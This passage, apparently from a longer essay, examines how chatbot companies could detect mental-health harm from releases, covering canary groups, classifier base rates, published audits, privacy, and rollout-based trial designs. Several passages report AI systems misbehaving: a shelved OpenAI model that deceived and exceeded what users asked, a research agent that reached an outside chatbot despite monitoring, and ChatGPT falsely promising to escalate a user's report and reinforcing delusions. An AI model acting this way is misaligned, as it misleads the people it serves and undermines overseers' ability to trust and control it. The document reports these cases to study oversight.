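That is four times as many people as in a large phase III drug trial. A weekly count of 12,000 would typically vary by about 110 by chance. By comparing the canary with the other 99 per cent of users, the company would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of about 310 people, or 2.6 per cent, in a single week.

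The rise could mean that the new version was making people feel worse, or that it was making people who were already suicidal more willing to say so. A fall would be just as ambiguous. A drug trial can settle such questions by assessing every participant again after eight weeks, but a chatbot company usually has only what people type afterwards, and someone who stops typing may have recovered, switched to another chatbot or died.

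Deaths would be a clearer measure, but they are rare. At 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year, 21 or 22 people in a canary of 8 million would die by suicide in an average week. If the new version raised the risk by 10 per cent, there would be about two more. Even if the company could identify every death, it would need to run the canary for about 36 weeks to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. It would also need to allow for repeated checks of the results during the run.

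A larger canary, with 10 per cent of users, would need only four weeks, but each week about 120,000 people with signs of suicidal planning would be using a version that might be making them worse. None of them would have agreed to take part in a trial, and no clinician would be watching them as the Therabot researchers watched their participants.

### Current practice at the main labs

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's current release process. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a new model moves from research to use inside the company and then to the public, with a safety review before each move. Employees use the model for real work before release, for instance through a staff version of ChatGPT. They are good at finding a coding agent that exceeds its permissions, but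 they include no 14-year-olds and are unlikely to include anyone in the middle of a manic episode.

After release, OpenAI's investigators look for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons, copying of the model, or misbehaviour by the model itself. The document describes no comparable post-release check for harm to users' mental health, which OpenAI tests for separately.

The company can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, 日本時事新聞 reports. Deciding to stop takes longer. In September 2026, monitoring software detected within 15 minutes that a research agent had found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. A person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. These delays were short because the software could recognise the forbidden behaviour, and nobody had to wait to see whether it caused harm.

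On 28 September 2026, OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked without checking with them. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, explains that the model had also become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that improvement against the unauthorised behaviour.

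This shows that OpenAI will give up a planned launch because of how a model behaves, which it failed to do in April 2025. It is weaker evidence about vulnerable users, because researchers can catch a model lying about its work without exposing any customers, whereas emotional dependence develops as real people use a model over time. OpenAI has not published the standard that the model failed to meet, so outsiders can't tell whether it was set in advance or staff decided after seeing the results.

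Other cautious releases in 2026 have mostly concerned security. In June the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, 2026). In August the company slowed the release of an earlier Astra model because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company will not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold for hacking until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. The framework also covers biological and chemical weapons and AI that improves itself, but it has no threshold for psychological harm.

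Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks for severe risks. Google DeepMind's also covers harmful manipulation, but this refers to misuse of a model to change people's beliefs on a large scale, rather than a chatbot gradually harming one person. Anthropic publishes results from tests of sycophancy and of conversations about suicide. None of the three companies appears to publish how large its canary groups are, how long it watches them, or which results would make it roll back a release.

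In March 2026 OpenAI indefinitely shelved a planned erotic chatbot, largely because of how it might affect users. Employees and investors had raised concerns that included unhealthy emotional dependence and minors seeing explicit content (Business Today, 2026). Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) reports that the company wanted long-term research first because there was little hard data on how intimate conversations with AI affect people. A canary release lasting a few days would most likely have shown that the people who tried the feature liked it, but it could not have supplied that data.

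## Monitoring conversations for signs of harm

At each stage of a chatbot's release, the company has to examine conversations or find out what happens to users afterwards, because ratings and usage can improve while a user's condition gets worse.

### Five things to watch

In the earlier example of the woman whose chatbot agreed that her employer was sending her coded messages, the first evidence is the chatbot's reply, which software can check within seconds. Her own messages then show her growing more certain. Over several weeks her pattern of use may change, for example if she starts writing at four in the morning. She or her sister may then complain to the company, and months later a hospital may admit her. The later evidence reveals more about her health, but it comes when people can do less to prevent the harm.

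| What to watch | Earliest useful result | Scale-only harms it could reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model responses | Minutes | Failures in long conversations or with several features on; rare bad replies; bad replies to people missing from the test | Whether a reply affected anyone |
| User messages | Days | Rare crises, including among people missing from the test | People who say nothing or stop using the chatbot |
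| Patterns of use | Weeks | Harms that build up slowly, such as dependence | Why someone uses the chatbot so much |
| Users' own reports | Days for complaints, months for surveys | Slow harms, harms nobody thought of, and changes in where a population looks for help | People who don't notice the harm or don't answer |
| Health outcomes | Months or years | Rare severe harms, slow harms and effects on a whole population | Who used the chatbot, unless someone recorded it |

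Checking model responses is the cheapest option because the company already has every reply. In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the world's fate was in his hands. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analysed more than a million words of the conversation with Brooks's permission. Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran the company's own safety tools on the transcript, and they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. But OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation at the time, and had not begun searching for psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

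*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* warns that compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people can develop without the chatbot writing anything overtly unsafe. A company might see these harms only in patterns of use, which can be ambiguous. For example, a user who writes all night may be a nurse on night shifts. No single observation period suits every case. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises a review of 36 cases reported in the media, in which people deteriorated after periods of use ranging from less than 48 hours to several months.

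Complaints can reveal problems that nobody had thought to measure. In March 2025, OpenAI executives were receiving emails from users about strange, revelatory conversations, according to the same article on the MIT Media Lab's website. Brooks tried to report his experience to ChatGPT, which falsely said it would escalate the conversation to OpenAI. A chatbot should direct users who try to report a problem to a reporting form that works.

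### Classifiers and the base-rate problem

No company could employ enough people to read every conversation, so most monitoring starts with a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. Some classifiers are small models trained on labelled examples. Others, often called LLM judges, are large language models given written instructions. A classifier's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of all other cases it does not flag.

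Suppose a classifier looks for signs of suicidal planning with 90 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity. At OpenAI's estimate of 0.15 per cent of users a week, 100,000 users would include 150 true cases:

| | True cases | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 135 | 999 | 1,134 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 98,851 | 98,866 |
| Total | 150 | 99,850 | 100,000 |

Only 135 of the 1,134 flagged users are true cases, or about 12 per cent. The classifier wrongly flags just 1 per cent of users who are not true cases, but there are so many of them that false alarms outnumber true cases by seven to one. This is the base-rate problem, and it affects any search for something rare.

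Better sensitivity would barely help. If the classifier caught all 150 cases, 13 per cent of flagged users would be true cases. Raising specificity to 99.9 per cent instead would increase that share to 57 per cent. A company can also run a second, slower check on the flagged conversations. If that check had 90 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first classifier's, about 55 per cent of the remaining users would be true cases. The two checks together would miss 28 or 29 of the 150 cases, compared with 15 for the classifier alone. Both checks are likely to wrongly flag some of the same song lyrics and crime novels, so the gain would be smaller.

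A classifier's accuracy per message can differ greatly from its accuracy per user. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless messages, someone who sends 50 of them in a week has about a 39 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

### Reviewing and acting on individual cases

Among 800 million weekly users, the same classifier would flag about 9 million people a week. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, the company would need about 19,000 full-time reviewers, who would spend most of their time on people showing no sign of suicidal planning.

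OpenAI's capacity seems to be far smaller. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. Such a team cannot serve as an emergency service, because even a correct flag may reach a person after the crisis has passed. Its reviews can still help OpenAI find faults in the model, for which a delay of a few days matters less.

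The right response to a flag depends on how often flags are wrong. If only one in eight flagged users needs help, showing all eight a crisis line's number does little harm, but sending police to all eight homes would be indefensible. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, a small team reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others and may refer imminent threats to the police. The company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

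Alerting a teenager's parents falls between these two. A false alarm could reveal to a violent parent something the teenager had good reason to hide, and a missed alert could leave the teenager alone in a crisis. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of missed alerts in October 2026.

A single flag is weak evidence, but many flags on one account are much stronger evidence. Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* reports that, according to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI's system flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages for self-harm content without intervening. If the allegation is accurate, the base-rate problem does not excuse the failure, because a company can reserve its few reviewers for accounts with repeated flags and still reach people like him.

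### Why trends can be informative anyway

False alarms do much less damage when a company compares groups, because both groups have them. If p is the true share of users with signs of suicidal planning, the classifier will flag:

0.9 × p + 0.01 × (1 − p)

At p = 0.15 per cent, that is 1.134 per cent of users, or about 90,700 people in a canary group of 8 million. If a new version increased p by a tenth, the count would rise by about 1,070. Chance would typically move the count by about 300, so the company would probably notice. In one week, it would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in p of about 8 per cent, or 2.6 per cent if it could count true cases perfectly.

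This works only if the classifier makes errors at the same rate for both versions. Suppose the new version encourages people to write more dramatically, and the classifier flags 1.1 per cent of harmless users instead of 1 per cent. That would add about 8,000 flags, over seven times as many as the real increase would. Clinicians could check for this by reading 2,000 flagged conversations from each version, but a sample of that size would reliably detect a rise in true cases only if the rise were about a quarter or more.

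Changing the classifier also makes measurements harder to compare over time. OpenAI warns that its later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones because its definitions and tools keep changing. Whenever it switches classifiers, it could keep the trend comparable by running the old and new ones on the same conversations for a month.

### The audit of 20,000 Ash conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed published audit of a deployed mental health chatbot. It tested whether the chatbot, Ash, gave crisis resources to users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's makers trained it to offer those resources, and a separate classifier scans users' messages and displays a banner with a crisis line when it detects a risk.

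The researchers randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. An LLM judge examined each one four times. Two psychologists read each conversation that the judge flagged but the classifier had missed, and a third settled disagreements.

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's flags needed for review | At least 1 of 4 | At least 3 of 4 |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
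| Already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as showing risk | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, with no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

The classifier had therefore missed 80 confirmed cases, and the chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of them. This is good evidence for having two safeguards that work differently. In one conversation, a user devised a code of colours and symbols for self-harm. The classifier missed a later message that used only the code, but the chatbot recognised the code and gave crisis resources.

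Stamatis and colleagues give a failure rate of 0.38 per cent by dividing three failures by the 800 conversations the judge flagged. But psychologists found no sign of risk in 264 of those conversations. Dividing the three failures by the 80 confirmed cases gives 3.75 per cent, which is too high for the whole system because it omits the 456 conversations the classifier caught. If all 456 were genuine cases, the rate would be about 0.6 per cent. The true rate is probably between 0.6 and 3.75 per cent, provided the judge missed very little.

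To check the judge, clinicians read another 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing its decisions. They found signs of risk in six, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. The researchers apply the rule of three and conclude that Ash fails in at most 0.5 per cent of all conversations. Because only 1 per cent of the conversations involved any risk, that limit would allow Ash to fail in half of the conversations that did. Six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39 per cent among people at risk.

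The judge flagged 11 of the 600 conversations, including all six true cases, so 54.5 per cent of its flags were correct. If only 0.15 per cent of conversations were true cases, about 15 per cent of the flags from an equally accurate judge would be correct. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot therefore cannot expect the same share of correct flags from the same software.

The researchers raised the threshold in December because September's false alarms took more time to review than the clinicians had. None of the 318 September conversations below the new threshold was a missed failure, so the change was reasonable. Still, a company that bases its threshold on staffing should keep checking a few conversations below it, since a new version may fail in less obvious ways.

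The audit covered only users who had agreed to share their data, and it did not check for delusions, mania or eating disorders. It also measured whether users received a crisis number, not whether they were helped. One of the three users whose conversations counted as failures had left feedback that the urge to self-harm went away after talking to Ash. Four of the six authors work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, which also partly funded a fifth author's research.

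### Coaching between therapy sessions

Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists, has monitored many more conversations. Its AI coach helps patients practise skills between appointments. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company oversaw 352,649 conversations over ten months.

Clinicians first set limits on what the coach may do and test it with simulated clients. During each conversation, a separate language model checks for signs of danger. If it detects a serious risk, it pauses the conversation, displays crisis resources and notifies the patient's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Another model later scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness. Clinicians read some of the results, mainly safety events, low scores and unusually long conversations,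 along with a random sample of conversations that raised no concern.

Clinicians judged flagged conversations to be lower quality about four times as often as unflagged ones. The automated scores therefore help clinicians choose what to read, but the paper does not give the two rates or the number of missed crises. The rates could be 4 and 1 per cent, or they could be 80 and 20 per cent, which would mean that a fifth of unflagged conversations were poor.

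The clinicians' reading led to two corrections. The safety model was interrupting people who described panic symptoms and sending them to crisis services unnecessarily, so Grow Therapy adjusted the model's thresholds. The coach was also taking clients' side in arguments with other people, and this got worse as it remembered more of what clients had told it. Grow Therapy reduced how much earlier conversation the coach could draw on, and its scores for avoiding sycophancy improved. Someone reading one reply at a time could easily have missed the side-taking, because each reply may seem merely supportive.

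Clients' language became more positive or hopeful in 61.9 per cent of conversations, according to automated scores. This is weak evidence of benefit because there was no control group, and a person may well sound more cheerful after an unhelpful reply, such as one that blames an argument entirely on their friend.

Grow Therapy can respond to alerts more safely than a general-purpose chatbot can, because every user has a therapist. A false alarm goes to someone who knows the patient and can judge whether it matters, whereas OpenAI would have to alert a stranger, a parent or the police. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, another advises it, and the fifth does research with it.

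### OpenAI's production measurements

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how much an update to ChatGPT had reduced replies in real use that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. Compared with the GPT-5 version released that August, the update reduced them by 65 per cent in both difficult mental health conversations and conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80 per cent where users seemed emotionally reliant on the chatbot.

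These are large improvements, but OpenAI did not publish the rates behind them. A 65 per cent reduction could mean a fall from 20 per cent of replies to 7, or from 1 per cent to 0.35. It also did not say whether it had compared randomly chosen groups of users over the same weeks, so changes in who was using ChatGPT could account for part of the difference.

Psychiatrists and psychologists also rated more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. They found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesired replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. The raters all came from a network of clinicians that OpenAI had assembled, and the company wrote the definitions for its automated measurements.

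The clinicians agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time about whether a reply was desirable, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Two clinicians who each approved 80 per cent of replies at random would agree 68 per cent of the time, falling to 50 per cent if each approved half. Without the approval rates, it is hard to tell how much of the agreement was due to chance.

This disagreement limits how precise a gate can be. If one clinician rates the old version and another rates the new one, the difference in scores may reflect the clinicians more than the update. The company can reduce this problem by having the same group rate both versions without knowing which is which. It should also examine the replies that divide the group, since a reply that three out of ten psychiatrists consider harmful may deserve attention even if the majority approve.

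### Psychiatric records, surveys and crisis lines

Outside researchers usually can't see conversations, but they can sometimes see what happened to patients. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, a Danish records study by Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, found 38 psychiatric patients with possible harm from chatbots. According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, their search included misspellings such as "ChatGBT" and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes and resolved their disagreements by discussion. The most common problem was worsening delusions, which affected 11 of the 38.

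The study's great advantage is that clinicians had examined these people and recorded their symptoms for ordinary medical reasons. But it almost certainly missed most chatbot users. Surveys cited in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* suggest that roughly 25 to 50 per cent of people use chatbots for mental health. If even a quarter of the 54,000 patients had done so, the notes would identify fewer than 1 in 100 of those users. Clinicians are also more likely to write down chatbot use that worries them, so the proportion harmed among the 126 can't be applied to other users.

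Aarhus University's *New research* reports that the number of entries describing potential harm rose clearly over time. The risk to each user may not have risen, since more patients were using chatbots and news coverage gave clinicians more reason to ask about them. Østergaard still thinks enough is known to advise people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be cautious. This advice is sensible, even though the study cannot show that chatbots caused patients' symptoms.

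*The Parallel Consultation* points out that patients may admit to using a chatbot without revealing what they told it. In *Digital Echo Chambers*, Aquilina (2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to hospital with total insomnia, hallucinations and delusions of grandeur. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages with a chatbot, beginning three months earlier, in which it suggested that she had supernatural powers. Her doctors might never have learned about these messages without the phone. She also had a cold and a low-grade fever, so the doctors had to investigate physical causes.

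Surveys can reach people who never see a psychiatrist. MPR News (2026) cites a Bipartisan Policy Center survey in which 3 in 10 adults used digital tools, including chatbots, for mental health. But counting users does not measure harm, and people in a severe crisis are unlikely to fill in a survey. Asking the same people every few months about sleep, loneliness and where they turn for help would be more useful, particularly if the survey began before a major release.

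Crisis lines could detect some effects on a whole population sooner than hospitals, because people call them during a crisis. Crisis lines do not appear to have published figures on callers' chatbot use. Call volume alone would be as ambiguous as the referral counts that California will collect. Once a caller was safe, counsellors could ask whether a chatbot had suggested the call and whether the caller had been discussing the crisis with one. Many callers wish to remain anonymous, so the answers would provide totals but could rarely be linked to a particular chatbot account.

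### Privacy

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and monitoring lets a company search what they said. The base-rate problem makes this intrusion worse, because if reviewers read the conversations of everyone the example classifier flagged, seven in eight of those people would have given no sign of suicidal planning.

People already read users' conversations for reasons other than safety. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate possible replies. The contractors don't see usernames, and a filter is supposed to remove personal details, but OpenAI acknowledges that some get through. Contractors sometimes also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include where the person lives. Some of the users had asked ChatGPT not to share their conversations.

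Records that a company keeps for safety can also reach government agencies. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the first half of 2026, along with 28 emergency requests. If OpenAI stored a label marking someone as suicidal, an agency could request that too. People who fear this may stop confiding in the chatbot, and those with nobody else to talk to would lose the most. The company would then record fewer suicidal conversations and might mistake the drop for an improvement.

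These are good reasons to limit monitoring, but abandoning it would leave a company unable to tell whether an update was hurting people. Several methods reduce the intrusion, at some cost in what the company can learn:

- **Sampling:** The company can estimate how often a common problem occurs by having clinicians read a few hundred random conversations. The Ash audit shows the weakness of this method, since 600 conversations contained only six people at risk.
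- **Aggregation:** Software can count flags for each version and age group, then delete the individual labels. This is enough to compare versions. But if the count rises, nobody can go back to find out why, and software counts only the harms that someone told it to look for.
- **Consented panels:** Volunteers can agree to share conversations, answer questions about their health and let researchers consult their medical records. A panel of 100,000 people could reveal slow, common harms, but at 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year it would be far too small to study deaths. People with paranoid delusions may also be especially unlikely to join.
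- **Access for outside researchers:** Independent researchers can analyse conversations on the company's computers and take away only results that identify nobody. This protects users less than aggregation does, but it allows someone other than the company to check its claims.

The case for giving outsiders access to conversations is strongest when the user has died. Laura Reiley's daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, died by suicide in February 2025 after discussing her suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT. Giacomazzo reports in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* that Reiley has urged OpenAI to let researchers study deceased users' conversations. Families could give permission, as Brooks did for his own transcript, though the conversations may contain secrets about living people.

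Researchers would need conversations from both users who died and similar users who survived. If they read only the conversations of people who died, they would probably find warning signs in many of them, but would not know how often the same signs appear in conversations of people who recovered.

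## Using the order of rollout to measure cause

Even with access to every conversation and hospital record, a company could not tell whether its chatbot had made people ill or had attracted people who were already ill. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, found that daily users had 30 per cent higher odds of at least moderate depression. Heavy use might cause depression, or depressed people might have more time to fill. In *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, those who used AI for companionship had slightly more depressive symptoms than others, but so did those who used it for programming. Programming with AI seems unlikely to cause depression, so students who program probably differ from other students in some other way, and the same may be true of students who use AI for companionship.

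A comparison group can change how a trial's results are interpreted. The three-week trial of the companion chatbot Replika used word games as a comparison. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were the more habit-forming of the two, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Without the word-game group, people who kept using Replika might have looked addicted.

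A staged rollout already makes some people wait for a new feature. If the order is random, the people still waiting show what would have happened without the feature. A canary release uses the same comparison, but usually for only hours or days, which is too short to detect harm that develops slowly.

### Stepped-wedge trials

In a stepped-wedge trial, groups receive something new one after another, in random order, until everyone has it. In *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial*, Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues (2015) trace the design to a hepatitis study in the Gambia.

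Suppose a chatbot company randomly divides its users into four equal groups and gives one more group a new feature every two months. The table shows crises per 10,000 users, with figures in bold for groups that have the feature. The background rate rises by 1 each period, and the feature adds 2.

| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | **18** | **19** | **20** | **21** |
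| B | 15 | 16 | **19** | **20** | **21** |
| C | 15 | 16 | 17 | **20** | **21** |
| D | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | **21** |

The bold figures average 20 and the others average 16, but this difference of 4 crises per 10,000 is twice the feature's true effect, because most of the bold figures come from later periods, when crises were more common anyway. Comparing groups within the same period gives the correct answer of 2 every time, though no comparison is possible in period 5, when everyone has the feature.

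Hemming and Taljaard (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, prefer an ordinary trial, in which half the groups wait until the end, whenever that is feasible. They accept the stepped wedge where a rollout has to be gradual and the realistic alternative is no randomised evaluation. Hargreaves and colleagues add the ethical condition that researchers who delay access mainly to measure an effect must be uncertain whether the intervention is better. A company already planning to release a feature in stages delays nobody further by drawing lots for the order.

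### Long-term holdbacks

A holdback keeps a comparison group after everyone else has the feature. A year-long version might look like this:

| Randomly chosen group | Share of users | Months 1 to 3 | Months 4 to 12 | After month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | Feature | Feature | Depends on results |
| Main | 85% | No feature | Feature | Depends on results |
| Holdback | 5% | No feature | No feature | Depends on results |

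A company can keep a holdback going for much longer. Since 2013, Facebook has shown no newsfeed adverts to a random 0.5 per cent of its users. Software assigns each account to a group when the person joins, and the account stays in that group permanently. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used this holdback to measure how much the adverts bother people. In 2022 they offered 53,083 users money to give up Facebook for a month. The median amount users wanted was $31.95 in the group without adverts and $31.04 in the group with them, which is not a significant difference.

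Their survey also has a weakness, because people in the two groups completed it at different rates. Of those who saw the invitation, 3.1 per cent finished the survey in the group without adverts, compared with 2.4 per cent in the group with them. Random assignment had made the two groups alike, but the people who answered may have differed. If a chatbot made some users too depressed to answer questionnaires, the remaining answers would make it look safer than it was.

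Such long comparisons are rare. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who said a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. Participants thought long-run effects rarely go in the opposite direction from short-run ones. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months in 95 per cent of 200 tests.

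In one exception, Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and other poor content for a random group of users. Those users were more active than everyone else after a month, but less active after two years. All this evidence is about how much people use a product, and nobody has comparable evidence about their mental health.

A holdback also needs to be designed to answer a question. According to *SQR* (2018), a paper on widening online experiments, most long-term holdouts end without anyone learning anything.

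### Staggered regional launches

Sometimes a company can't randomise individuals, for example because a feature is legal in one country before another. It can then compare changes between regions, a method known as difference-in-differences. Suppose a feature reaches region A in January and region B in July:

| Crises per 10,000 users | Before January | January to June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
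| Region A (has the feature from January) | 20 | 24 | +4 |
| Region B (still waiting) | 15 | 17 | +2 |

If region A's rate would have risen by 2 without the feature, as region B's did, the feature added 2 crises per 10,000. The assumption that both rates would have changed by the same amount is called parallel trends. But if region A's rate would instead have risen by the same percentage as region B's, about 13 per cent, it would have reached 22.7, and the feature added only 1.3. The further apart the regions' starting rates are, the more the answer depends on which assumption is right. Choosing the order of rollout at random helps only if there are many regions.

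### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook's early expansion happened to follow this pattern. It opened at Harvard in February 2004, spread to other selective colleges and then to hundreds more, and admitted the general public in September 2006. Students needed a college email address to join, so those at colleges Facebook had not yet reached mostly could not.

In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) worked out when Facebook reached 775 colleges, partly from archived copies of Facebook's front page. They combined these dates with more than 430,000 responses to a national student health survey that ran twice a year from 2000 to 2008. To protect colleges' privacy, the survey's owner revealed only the semester when each college got Facebook, which left four groups to compare. They controlled for lasting differences between colleges and for changes that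 affected all students at once, and tested whether mental health worsened more where Facebook had arrived than where it had not.

Facebook's arrival at a college raised students' scores on an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.15). Braghieri and colleagues equate this to a rise in depression from 25 to 27 per cent of students, or about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. The survey data don't show who used Facebook, so the figure covers all students, including the roughly 15 per cent who never joined.

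Symptoms worsened most among students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics put them at higher risk of mental illness. The most susceptible fifth also became more likely to be diagnosed with depression, receive therapy or take antidepressants. The effects grew with the number of semesters of access. The researchers think the main cause was that students compared themselves unfavorably with other students, since the effect was larger among those likely to feel left out, such as students living off campus.

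The main criticism is that the groups of colleges compared may have been too different. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, points out that the first group consisted of elite universities while the last included many community colleges. Students in the first group already had worse mental health before Facebook, by about as much as the effect the study found. Dropping that group reduces the estimate to 0.059, which is not statistically significant, and dropping the last group also removes significance. Eckles doubts that mental health at Harvard and at a community college would have followed the same trend without Facebook.

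Braghieri and colleagues replied that leaving out the first group could hide a real effect, because its students were at higher risk and had Facebook the longest. They had also found no sign of diverging trends before Facebook arrived. When they compared students at the same college in the same semester who had had Facebook for different lengths of time, longer exposure was again associated with worse mental health. Together these checks make modest harm from early Facebook more likely than not, but Eckles is right that the elite universities were a poor match for the rest. The result also provides little evidence about later versions, since Facebook did not yet have a feed of content.

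The study was published in 2022, but someone could have found this effect much sooner. The survey was already running when Facebook launched, and the last colleges in the comparison got access in autumn 2005, about a year before the public did. Facebook knew its own launch dates, which the researchers later had to reconstruct. An analysis then would have been less precise, because few students had used the site for long, but it could have given a warning before the site opened to everyone. If Facebook had also chosen at random which of several similar colleges came next, Eckles's objection would largely disappear.

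### Testing long-term memory

A company that wants to add long-term memory to a chatbot could use the year-long holdback described above, putting two accounts in the same group when it can tell they belong to the same person.

Memory may change how people write, which would distort a count of conversations that show signs of a crisis. A better main outcome is the score on a depression questionnaire, identical for both groups, with loneliness, sleep and dependence as secondary outcomes. The company should recruit volunteers for the questionnaire before it draws lots, so that it knows who later stops answering. They would answer at the start and every three months for a year, because the system has little stored about a person in the first week and more each month.

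The number of volunteers depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. If the company wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as Facebook's, d = 0.085 standard deviations, each group needs:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 15.7 ÷ 0.085² ≈ 2,170 people

If half the people offered memory switched it off, the average effect would halve and the company would need four times as many people, about 8,700 per group. If 40 per cent also stopped answering, it would have to recruit about 14,500 per group. That is large for a therapy trial but small for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

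A general sample could still miss a harm to vulnerable people. If a memory feature worsened depression by half a standard deviation in 5 per cent of users and affected nobody else, the average effect would be 0.025 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 25,000 people per group. A trial that recruited only those vulnerable users would need about 63 per group, so the company should also run one.

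### Rivals, friends and updates

People in the holdback group, who don't have the memory feature, may switch to a rival chatbot that has it. If a fifth of them did, the measured effect would shrink by about a fifth, and the company would need over 50% more volunteers to detect it. The company should keep surveying people who leave and count them in their original group, since they may be doing worst.

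Users can also affect one another. A private memory feature is unlikely to affect strangers, but a teenager who confides in a chatbot may stop confiding in a friend who is in the holdback. The problem is greater for features that people share. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) covers features that work only between pairs of people, such as a shared chat. If 10 per cent of users are in a holdback, everyone else is unable to use the feature with about a tenth of their contacts, so a simple comparison understates the feature's effect by roughly a tenth.

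The company could instead randomise whole schools, much as Facebook launched to whole colleges at a time. Pupils at the same school tend to be alike, so each one adds less information. With 200 users per school and a correlation of 0.02 between schoolmates' outcomes, the company would need about five times as many people as if it randomised individual pupils, or 54 schools in each group.

Model updates are the hardest problem, because a popular chatbot may change several times in a year. Keeping the holdback group on the old model would mix the effect of memory with the effects of every update, and would leave people using a model with known faults. Giving both groups each update keeps memory as the only difference between them, but the result is then an average over several models, what Sigerson and colleagues call an evolving treatment. Memory might be harmless with one model and harmful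 with the next. Staggered starts can help, because people who get memory in month 8 have used it only with the newer models. The company can compare them with people who have had it since month 1, though the two groups also differ in how long they have used it.

### Consent

For a week in January 2012, Facebook reduced the number of positive or negative posts in the feeds of about 689,000 people to see whether emotions spread online. The average effect was tiny. When the study appeared in 2014, many people were angry that nobody had asked them. Facebook apologised and revised its internal review process, but argued that it had told people in its terms of service that such research was possible. *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* (Ferrara and Yang, 2015) notes that the consequences for the people involved were unknown. The average effect could have been tiny even if a few people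 who were already depressed became seriously distressed.

Koko, an online service where people support one another, drew similar anger over a test in October 2022. Its volunteers could draft messages with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and edit them before sending. About 4,000 people received some 30,000 of these messages. Most of Koko's users are adolescents, according to a *New Scientist* report in the AI Incident Database.

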